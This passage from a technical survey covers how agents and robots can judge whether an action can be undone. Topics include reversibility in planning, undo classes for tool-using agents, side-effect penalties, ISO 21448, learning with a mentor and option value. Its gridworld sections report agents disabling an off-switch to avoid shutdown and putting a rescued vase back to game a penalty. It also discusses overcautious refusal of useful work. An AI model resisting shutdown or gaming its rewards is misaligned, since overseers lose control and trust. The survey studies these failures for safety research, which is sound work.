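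A half-second horizon suits a robot that falls over quickly, but it is little guide to the right horizon for a robot working in a kitchen. The link between a state and a failure is generally less certain when the failure comes later, so Ju and colleagues give later failures less weight in training. As a result, their critic learns least from the slowest failures within its horizon.

World models are also limited in how far ahead they can predict. In their simulated car test, Nakamura and colleagues ran each prediction for only 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep it from drifting too far from the training data. The value function can still reflect failures further ahead, because each state's value depends on the next one's. But it then relies on a long chain of estimates, and an error in any of them can hide a later failure.

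Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that even accurate longer predictions would not be enough, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unsafe outcome. In their example, a car merges a little assertively and hits no one, but causes a chain of braking behind it. They want the system to record what it did, what followed and which assumptions failed, and to use that record in later decisions. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, but the argument also holds for simple cases.

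Suppose the kitchen robot leaves the floor slightly damp every day. Each mopping is harmless by itself, and a model that looks one day ahead would correctly predict no damage, but after three months the boards swell. If the state contains only today's camera image, day 1 and day 89 look the same, and no filter can treat them differently. A moisture reading or a count of moppings would distinguish them, but to learn where the limit lies, the robot would also need recordings of floors that swelled.

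## Judging whether an action can be undone, and at what cost

A designer who has no recordings of swollen floors can still ask whether the robot's action can be undone. If it can, an unforeseen mistake requires only the effort of undoing it, provided somebody notices in time. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, have studied this question since at least 2000. More recently, developers of software agents have begun to classify actions by how well they can be undone.

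### Weak and strong reversibility

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable if, wherever the agent applies it, some plan leads back to exactly the previous state. The plan can take several steps. For example, if a controller switches off an instrument on a satellite, switching it on again erases its calibration, so the controller also has to turn the satellite towards a calibration target and recalibrate the instrument. How to turn depends on where the satellite is pointing, so the plan has to branch.

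This definition assumes that each action has only one possible result. Med, Chrpa and colleagues removed that assumption in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024). They call an action weakly reversible if, after each possible result, the agent has some chance of returning to the earlier state, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees that the agent eventually returns.

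In their example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window, and the window may break when the agent closes it. Airing the room is then only weakly reversible, because the agent cannot repair broken glass. If the window breaks only in a draught, the agent can shut the door first and then close the window safely, so airing a room whose door was shut to begin with is strongly reversible.

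The door may fail to close, in which case the agent tries again. The guarantee therefore needs a fairness assumption. Under this assumption, if the agent repeats an action forever, each possible result occurs infinitely often, so the door eventually closes. This is reasonable for a sticky latch that catches seven times out of ten, but false if a chair is blocking the door, because every push will fail. A designer who relies on strong reversibility has to know which kind of failure the model describes.

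Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that deciding whether an action is strongly reversible takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What it costs to get back

Even a guaranteed way to undo an action is of little use if it costs more than the mistake. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, November 2026) adds a budget to the definitions of weak and strong reversibility. An action is weakly reversible within a budget k if, after every possible result, at least one successful way back to the original state costs at most k. It is strongly reversible within k if some policy returns the agent to that state for at most k, however the steps turn out.

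They illustrate this with an agent that shops online. Every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10.

| Action to undo | Its result | Way back | Cost at best | Cost at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add item to cart | Item is in the cart | Remove it | 1 | 1 |
| Add item to cart | Item has become unavailable | Search again | 1 | 1 |
| Place order | Not yet shipped | Cancel, search, add to cart | 3 | No limit |
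| Place order | Shipped | Return, search, add to cart | 12 | No limit |

Undoing the order means returning to the state just before it, with the item in the cart. Because the order may already have shipped, the agent needs a budget of 12 even if every step succeeds. Adding the item to the cart can fail if the item becomes unavailable, and then the agent has to search again. Each failed attempt adds 2 to the cost. Under the fairness assumption, an attempt eventually succeeds, but any number may fail first, so the order is strongly reversible with no upper limit on the cost.

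Canonaco and colleagues do not calculate an average cost, because this kind of planning model contains no probabilities. A designer who can estimate the failure rate can get a more useful figure than "no limit". For example, if each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, undoing a shipped order costs 14 on average and more than 20 in about 3% of cases.

The cost also depends on what counts as undoing the action. A customer who only wants a refund doesn't need the item in the cart again, so undoing that customer's order costs exactly 1 before shipping and 10 afterwards, and the worst-case cost is no longer unlimited.

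Waiting can make an action harder to undo. An order, for example, is harder to cancel once it has shipped. When harm is slow to appear, the designer has to compare how long the action can still be undone with how long the harm takes to show. Mopping with the new floor product may be reversible for only a few hours, during which nobody has a reason to reverse it.

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found at least a possible way to undo 900 of them. For 383 of these they found a guaranteed way with a limit on its cost, and for 506 a guaranteed way without a cost limit. Almost all of the 506 came from a single problem, so the proportions are weak evidence about other domains. They proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify the other 813, partly because proving that an action can't be undone is hard. To keep the search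 small, they considered only plans that involve the variables in the action's preconditions, so lower-cost ways to undo an action may exist.

### Five classes for software agents

A planner needs a model of every action, but software agents seldom have one for the tools they use. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes that people assign each tool to one of five classes in advance. The last column of the table adds possible counterparts for the kitchen robot.

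| Class | What recovery takes | Possible kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Looking into the fridge |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Moving a cup along a shelf |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Using up the milk and ordering more |
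| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Scratching the worktop |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Breaking an heirloom |

The kitchen examples follow the general descriptions, but the scheme also puts all changes to physical state in R3, so moving a cup gets the same rating as scratching the worktop. The rule may suit software agents that occasionally operate a device, but a robot designer would have to drop it, since nearly everything a robot does changes physical state.

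Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A robot that photographs a table before tidying it meets the first condition and can probably put everything back. But if it moves a box of pills into a cupboard and the owner misses a dose because the box is out of sight, putting the box back does not undo the missed dose.

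Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The protocol already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but those marks cannot express compensation. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks into classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class than in the registry.

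The registry's ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower. The 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the review was not independent. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong, because it treated a browser search tool as having no effect when the tool can write its output to a file.

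Sufi rated only two tools as restorable, although the sample included all 31 that have that rating in the registry. One source of disagreement is what counts as an outsider seeing the change. Incidental notifications, such as an automatic email about a changed file, don't count under the registry's definition, but a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class. Two careful people could therefore classify a tool differently even if they agree on everything it does.

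### Testing the undo command

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing works in practice, using small made-up text files, Git projects (Git records successive versions of files) and SQLite databases. The table shows what happened when they tried to undo each action by the obvious method.

| What the agent did | What happened before the undo | Result of the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Nothing | The saved copy restored the file exactly |
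| Edited a file | Someone edited another paragraph | The saved copy erased that person's work |
| Saved a version in Git | Nothing | Git returned to its earlier state |
| Saved a version in Git during an unfinished merge | Nothing | The files returned, but Git lost its record of the merge |
| Saved a version in Git | A colleague saved another version | Git dropped the colleague's version from the branch and kept the agent's |
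| Created a database table | Nothing | Deleting the table worked, but automatic numbering left an empty internal table |
| Created a database table | Someone added a row | Deleting the table also deleted the row |

In the last case, the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a test that only compares it with the earlier state would count the undo as a success. A better test also checks that the work others did after the agent acted is still there.

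More careful methods avoided the losses. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. Another compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Saving the old values before a database update made it possible to reverse a change that the registry lists as irreversible. An action's class therefore depends on both the action and the preparations for undoing it, and a designer can sometimes lower the class by having the agent save a copy first.

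The tests used only a few hand-picked cases, and none of the later edits happened while the undo was running. The tests show that an undo command can fail in ordinary use, but not how often it does.

### When the user changes the request

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes for a different purpose. Its agents work on tasks such as planning an event while the user watches and may change the request at any time. An action is idempotent if it changes nothing in the outside world, reversible if another action exactly cancels it, compensable if a further action makes the result acceptable, and irreversible otherwise. "Idempotent" is an odd name for the harmless class, because it normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

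The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent message as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget the content. A correction is enough if the agent gave the wrong time for a dinner, but it does not help if the agent sent someone's medical records to a stranger. The designer should therefore classify the content of the message as well as the act of sending it.

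When a request changes, Zhai and colleagues' agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan from there. They compared this with undoing everything and starting again, in 144 runs of each method with simulated tools. A language model rated the results about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The selective method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart, but it used about 17% more tokens (the units of text a language model processes). Its savings therefore matter most when an action, such as booking a venue, is expensive to redo.

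### Measuring lost options

All these classes require a person to say what undoing each action would involve. In 2018 and 2019, reinforcement learning researchers tried to avoid this by giving agents a general penalty for actions that reduced what they could do afterwards.

A simple version penalises the agent if it can no longer get back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state b that shows how things would otherwise have been:

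d(s; b) = average over all states x of max{ R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 }

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version, it also falls with the number of steps needed.

Suppose a kitchen's state consists only of whether each of three cups is intact, and the robot can break cups but not mend them. With all cups intact, the robot can reach all eight possible states. Once it breaks a cup, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8. Breaking a second cup removes another two states, and breaking the third removes one more. The measure now distinguishes one broken cup from three, but each further cup counts half as much as the one before. With ten cups, breaking the last would add only about a thousandth to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could reduce this distortion but requires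 somebody to supply the weights.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The agent gets a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and learns how well it could pursue each one. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent subtracts a scaled version of this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, from its reward for the task. The idea is that a broken machine or a spilled tin of paint interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify. In their tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effects. But the penalty also discourages useful work, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished its task.

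The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve more if it prevents the shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want.

### What would have happened otherwise

The choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible and would have triggered the penalty, so the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

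If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the sushi is no longer a problem, but the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every further moment it stayed intact counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

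Stepwise inaction avoids both faults by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the agent isn't penalized for the damage. This can be fixed by comparing two simulations, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from that step on. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the comparison captures the damage.

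In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty for disabling an off-switch depends heavily on what the agent is assumed to do after one step of inaction. The agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the simulation assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing, the agent is shut down and the penalty rises to 250.

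For the blanket on the heater, such a simulation would have to cover half an hour, or 18,000 steps at ten steps a second. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead, which is less than a second for this robot. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps but discount them, so even with a discount factor of 0.9999 per step, only about 17% of the penalty for the fire would remain. Either way, the simulation can reveal only effects it already models, so it would miss those of the new floor product.

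Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the car's actions are compared with that crash, spilling coffee adds no penalty. The kitchen robot has the same problem when it is holding a pan of hot oil and doing nothing means switching off its motors. Stepwise inaction also never penalises the robot for leaving things alone, so if a child drops the blanket on the heater, the robot can drive past without penalty.

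### The gridworld results and later work

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction and simulated delays avoided the side effect in all five. The original form of relative reachability, which uses a baseline where the agent never acted, failed in two, disabling the off-switch in one and putting the rescued object back on the belt in the other. They expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same design choices as their own method, so the results are stronger evidence for the baseline and the two-sided penalty than for using goals instead of states. Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with stepwise inaction, neither measure interfered, put the vase back or pushed a box into a corner.

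These agents operated in worlds small enough to list every state. The methods that simulated delays used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each gridworld, and wrote that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex.

Later work builds on attainable utility preservation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes it in a longer study of AI systems that seek power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the learned Q-values and adjusts λ while the agent runs. This gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which the fixed λ used in 2019 did not provide.

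### What counts as the same state

Whether an action is reversible depends on which differences people agree to ignore. In one of the planning problems of Daum and colleagues, an agent undoes a flight by refuelling the plane, flying it back and refuelling it again. This restores the plane's original location and fuel level, so the undo is exact within the model. The fuel for both flights is gone, but the model leaves out the airport's fuel supply. If it included that supply, undoing any flight would also require a fuel delivery.

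Daum and colleagues also define a looser property than undoability, called rectifiability, which requires only a return to a state at least as good as the one before the action. In their example, no action can make a rewound film "not rewound" again, so rewinding is not undoable, but the agent can reset the counter and end up no worse off. They count a state as at least as good if every fact that was true before is true again, even if other facts have also become true. That works in a model where no goal or action requires a fact to be false. In a kitchen, "the hob is on" would count as a harmless extra fact, so the designer has to describe the state in terms of things people want, such as "the hob is off".

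Nobody can reverse the passage of time, so every practical definition of reversibility ignores it in some way. Zhai and colleagues treat time and tokens as sunk costs outside the state. Turner and colleagues warn that comparing the current state with the starting state can penalise an agent because a clock's hands have moved. Leaving out time is usually harmless, but not when the delay itself does damage. For example, a robot might take frozen food out to make room and put it back three hours later. The food ends up in the same drawer at the same temperature, but it has thawed and refrozen. The state therefore needs a variable for how long the food was warm, even if it leaves out the time of day.

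People's memories are harder to leave out, because they can change what people do next. If the robot reads a private letter aloud to a guest, putting the letter back in its envelope does not restore the owner's privacy. Replacing a broken cup with an identical one may satisfy a café, but not someone whose grandmother gave them the original. In both cases, the person affected has to decide whether the result is equivalent, and a robot cannot work that out from camera images. Methods that learn reversibility from labelled experience have the same difficulty, because the labels depend on what the labeller counts as restored.

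Adding detail to the state can also make the word "reversible" useless. The count of moppings helps predict slow damage to the boards, but it never goes down. If undoing a mopping requires restoring the count, every mopping is irreversible, even one that leaves no trace on the floor. The designer can keep the count for predicting damage and leave it out of the comparison that decides whether an action has been undone. A moisture reading belongs in both the prediction and the comparison, because the floor can dry out and the robot can check that it has.

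## Classifying states whose long-run effects are unknown

A moisture sensor can show that a floor has dried, but no sensor can show how a new cleaning product will affect the wood over the next two years. The designer still has to classify the freshly mopped floor, because the robot must either use the product or not.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers face a similar problem. A driver-assistance system whose parts all work as designed can still cause an accident in a situation its designers did not foresee. ISO 21448 covers such accidents, while ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics. The first edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), sorts driving scenarios into four areas. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, so unlike a state, it covers a stretch of time.

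| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The first edition labels the two columns "safe" and "unsafe". A later draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), replaces "unsafe" with "hazardous". The current edition, ISO (2022), keeps the four areas.

A scenario can move between areas. In one of ISO's examples, a car's software recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. The scenario is in Area 3 until somebody thinks of it or sees it in a test, which moves it to Area 2. If engineers then add a braking system with independent sensors that avoids the collision, it moves to Area 1. Engineers can also deal with a scenario in Area 2 by restricting how people use the car. For example, a large object sticking out of the open boot of a self-parking car could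 hit something, so the designer can allow automatic parking only when the boot is closed.

Engineers therefore shrink Area 3 by discovering hazardous scenarios, and each scenario they discover makes Area 2 larger until they have dealt with it. ISO's goal is to make Area 3 as small as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", though not necessarily empty, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

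Engineers cannot count the scenarios in Area 3, but they can estimate how often a car would meet one. ISO mentions endurance runs with a minimum length and a maximum number of failures. If a car drives a million kilometres in typical conditions without meeting a new hazardous scenario, its makers can be 95% confident that it would meet fewer than about three such scenarios per million kilometres.

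This calculation works only for harm that appears during the test. If robots mopped 10,000 floors for six months without visible damage, it would put the limit at three damaged floors in 10,000, even if all 10,000 floors were going to show damage later. The 2021 draft adds monitoring after the cars go on sale, which can detect late harm but not prevent the first cases.

The floor product also has no clear place among the four areas. The designer knows the scenario, a robot mopping a wooden floor with this product, but doesn't know whether it is hazardous, so it could belong in Area 1 or Area 2. Until somebody finds out which, the designer needs a rule for what the robot should do.

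### Why an agent cannot learn alone when mistakes are permanent

The simplest rule is to let the robot try the product and learn from the result. Most learning algorithms work this way, which is reasonable if the agent can make up for early mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this rule fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. If it avoids an untried action, it may miss the high reward, and if it tries the action, it may get low reward forever, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

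Researchers therefore need a further assumption to prove that an agent can learn well. Many assume that every error is recoverable, because someone resets the agent from time to time or it can get from any state to any other. Some judge the agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell succeeds whatever it does, since all its actions are equally good. Others assume that the agent already knows the exact safety rule or a policy certain to be safe.

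Plaut and colleagues assume instead that the agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. This assumption suits systems that already work alongside people, such as a car with a backup driver.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents the simplest version of this idea, in which the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps. For example, a robot that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% each day has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days.

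The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has to apply them to inputs it has not asked about. The paper assumes that this works for similar inputs:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action for input x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action for x′ on x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

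Even with this assumption, no algorithm works for every possible mentor. In the worst case, the agent must either keep asking questions at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The paper gives an algorithm that works if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. As T grows, the rate of questions falls to zero, and so does the gap between the mentor's and the agent's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe.

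This is a much stronger guarantee than learning theory usually provides. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. Its average rate of serious mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1%. That counts as success by the usual standard, although a single catastrophe would have ended the run.

The 2025 paper extends the method to agents that also have a task to do. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare. The result holds without resets and with infinitely many possible states.

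However, the guarantee takes effect slowly. For states with n dimensions, the limit on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the average shortfall per step therefore takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for n = 1 and about four million for n = 10. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot may learn faster.

In the kitchen, asking a person works well for bleach and ammonia, because many people know not to mix them. But the robot has to judge similarity by what the bottles contain. Ammonia solution looks like water, so if the robot compares only camera images, it will treat permission to pour water into the basin as permission to pour ammonia.

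Asking the mentor helps less with the floor product. The theory compares the robot's performance only with that of its mentor, here the homeowner, who will tell the robot to go ahead if they see nothing wrong with the product. The robot will then ruin the floor even though it performs as well as its mentor.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Sometimes no mentor is available, or a company has too many robots to supervise each one. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstain. Committing gives a reward of at most 1 but can lead to a huge loss, while abstaining always gives 0. Each input is a point in space, and its distance from the origin measures how unlike the training data it is. Committing is worthwhile at the origin, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit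 of distance between inputs.

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Their proof relies on inputs with outliers so extreme that the average distance from the origin is infinite, so the result shows what can go wrong in principle.

Caution does not always help either. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps, L is 1, and every input lies at distance 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Committing once risks losing 999, while never committing risks missing a total of 1,000. If all inputs are this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee good results, and Liaw and Plaut recommend always abstaining.

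Their own algorithm handles situations between these extremes. It defines a trusted region around the origin, with a radius of ln T, and divides it into small cubes. The agent always abstains outside this region. Inside it, the agent commits in each cube until the results there show, after allowing for noise, that committing does harm. It then abstains in that cube permanently. If the inputs are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the average shortfall per step falls to zero as T grows.

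We can conclude little from this about short periods. With two-dimensional inputs and 10,000 steps, the trusted region contains more than 26,000 squares, so the agent could not try them all. Liaw and Plaut also point out that no error in their model is permanent in the strict sense, because a long enough run of good steps can outweigh any single loss.

The method suits harm that appears quickly. If an unfamiliar jar starts to slip in the robot's grip, the robot can learn to leave such jars alone. Early results are misleading when harm is slow, because every mopping counts as a success until the boards show damage. A designer should therefore not let the robot use its own experience to move a slow-acting product into the trusted region.

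### Expert estimates for a vehicle under the ice

People with relevant experience can sometimes estimate a risk that nobody has measured. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes a formal way to collect such estimates. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) gives detailed figures for Autosub3, an uncrewed research submarine. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton wanted to send Autosub3 beneath the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, and had lost the submarine's predecessor under another ice shelf in 2005.

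Autosub3 had completed more than forty missions and had never been lost, so there were no losses to count. There were, however, records of 67 faults. For each one, the experts estimated how likely it would be to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Eight outside experts rated 63 of the faults. The centre's own three experts rated the remaining four, three of which appear here:

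| Fault | Open water | Coastal water | Sea ice | Ice shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault on mission 423 | 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fault on mission 424 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fault on mission 426 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 67% |

The fault on mission 426 is 670 times as likely to be fatal under an ice shelf as in open water. In open water, a vehicle in trouble can often surface and wait for its ship, but under an ice shelf it can't surface. Whether a fault leaves the vehicle in a recoverable or irrecoverable state can therefore depend on where it occurs.

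The outside experts disagreed widely. One put the average chance that a fault would be fatal under an ice shelf at 7%, and another put it at 39%. Brito and Griffiths divided the experts into optimists and pessimists, averaged the answers within each group and calculated the risk separately for each. The two groups still agreed about some of the worst faults. Both thought a line wrapped around the propulsion motor would very probably be fatal under an ice shelf, with the optimists putting the chance at 98% and the pessimists at 83%.

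Brito and Griffiths used these ratings to calculate how the chance of losing the vehicle grows with distance. The smallest plan for the expedition had three missions in open water and three under the ice. The centre's director would accept a 10% chance of loss for this plan, but the estimates were 26% from the optimists and 56% from the pessimists.

The team redesigned a faulty actuator and removed its faults from the calculation. They also planned to watch the vehicle for the first 28 km of each mission before sending it under the ice, because early faults were the most dangerous. In the optimists' model, the chance of survival fell by about ten percentage points in the first 30 km and by two in the next 70 km. With these changes, and assuming ten short trial missions without a fault, the plan met the director's limit.

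On the fourth mission under the glacier, the vehicle hit the ice 55 km from the edge but returned with a damaged nose. The centre's experts gave such an incident a 58% chance of causing the vehicle's loss. After adding the incident to the model, Brito and Griffiths put the risk of loss for the two remaining missions at about 9%. The director approved them, and the vehicle returned from both. It would probably have done so even if the risk had been 30%, so its return does not show that the estimate was right.

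The designer of the kitchen robot could similarly ask chemists and floor fitters how likely visible damage is within two years if this product soaks into this wood. It is best to ask each expert separately and keep the range of answers, because an average would hide any disagreement. The answers would still deserve less confidence than those about Autosub3, because the underwater vehicle experts were judging faults that had already happened in machines they understood, while nobody has seen what this product does to wood over two years.

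### What waiting is worth

The designer can also delay the decision until better evidence arrives. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the value of waiting in decisions about land and developed the idea that became known as option value. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but they cannot get the old forest back after building it.

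Suppose using the new floor product has a value of 10 because it cleans better than the old one. With probability 0.1, it also does permanent damage that subtracts 80, for a net value of −70. A test that determines whether it does this damage subtracts 1, including the effect of the delay.

| Choice | Product is harmless (90%) | Product does damage (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 10 | −70 | 2 |
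| Test it, then decide | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Wait at the same cost, learn nothing, then use it | 9 | −71 | 1 |

Testing the product first is worth four times as much as using it now, because the robot then uses it only if it turns out to be harmless. Using it now still looks acceptable if judged by its average result, which is positive. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain results with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

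Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original model. In a simple case like this one, where the alternative to using the product is worth 0, the option value is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where B is the benefit of using the product and E stands for the average. The first term is the average result if the designer learns B before deciding, and the second is the average result if the designer has to decide without knowing it. Here the terms are 9 and 2, so the option value is 7. The designer should be willing to pay up to 7 for the test and the delay together.

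The option value is never negative, but it can be zero. If a floor fitter could repair the damage for 5, the product would be worth using whatever the test result, so there would be no reason to pay for a test. The option value is also zero if no information will arrive, as in the last row of the table. The OECD therefore lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the conditions for a positive option value.

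Few tests are conclusive. A laboratory can speed up ageing with heat and damp, but this might miss some kinds of damage. If the test never gives a false alarm and detects a harmful product with probability q, testing first is worth 1 + 7q. With a test that detects 60% of harmful products, that is 5.2. Testing first is better than using the product at once if the test detects more than one in seven harmful products. Testing the product with a month of ordinary mopping would be little better than waiting and learning nothing.

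The case for waiting is also weaker when the designer can choose how much of an action to take. The proof covers all-or-nothing decisions, and its conclusion does not always hold for decisions about quantity. For example, a robot could mop one corner of the floor with the new product, which would limit the possible damage and provide evidence about the product's effects.

### The debate over precaution

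Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle for cases where long-run effects are uncertain. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious and irreversible damage" (quoted in Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000). Applied to robots, this would mean treating a state as irrecoverable if there is a credible threat of such damage, even without proof.

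Critics object that inaction can also do harm. If a robot will not clean a greasy kitchen floor with an unfamiliar product, somebody may slip on it. Liaw and Plaut's model cannot represent this harm, because abstaining never incurs a loss in that model. The option-value calculation can, because the designer can add the harm to the loss from waiting. If the total loss from waiting exceeds 7, using the product now is the better choice. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or cause the best moment for it to be missed.

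Caution can also stop a robot from doing any useful work. Almost every home contains something a robot has not met before, so a filter like Seo and colleagues', which avoids everything unfamiliar, would often interrupt it. Plaut and colleagues' agent partly solves this by asking for help less often as it learns. A manufacturer can speed this up by sharing each answer among all its robots, so one test of a floor product serves every home with the same kind of floor. But sharing does not help with conditions specific to one home, such as worn varnish on an old floor.

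Another objection is that precaution may forbid every option. The new product might damage the floor, but so might the old one, which may not have had a two-year test either. If the robot stops mopping, grit may scratch the boards. A rule against any action that might do permanent damage forbids both products, and if it also covers inaction, the robot has no permitted choice. Legal scholars have also found the term "irreversible" too broad. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible.

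It is best to compare the options and apply the same standard of evidence to each. If an old product has been used for twenty years with no reports of damage, it is probably less risky than one nobody has used for more than a month. Limiting the rule to serious harm also helps, because otherwise a worn sponge would require the same precautions as a ruined floor.

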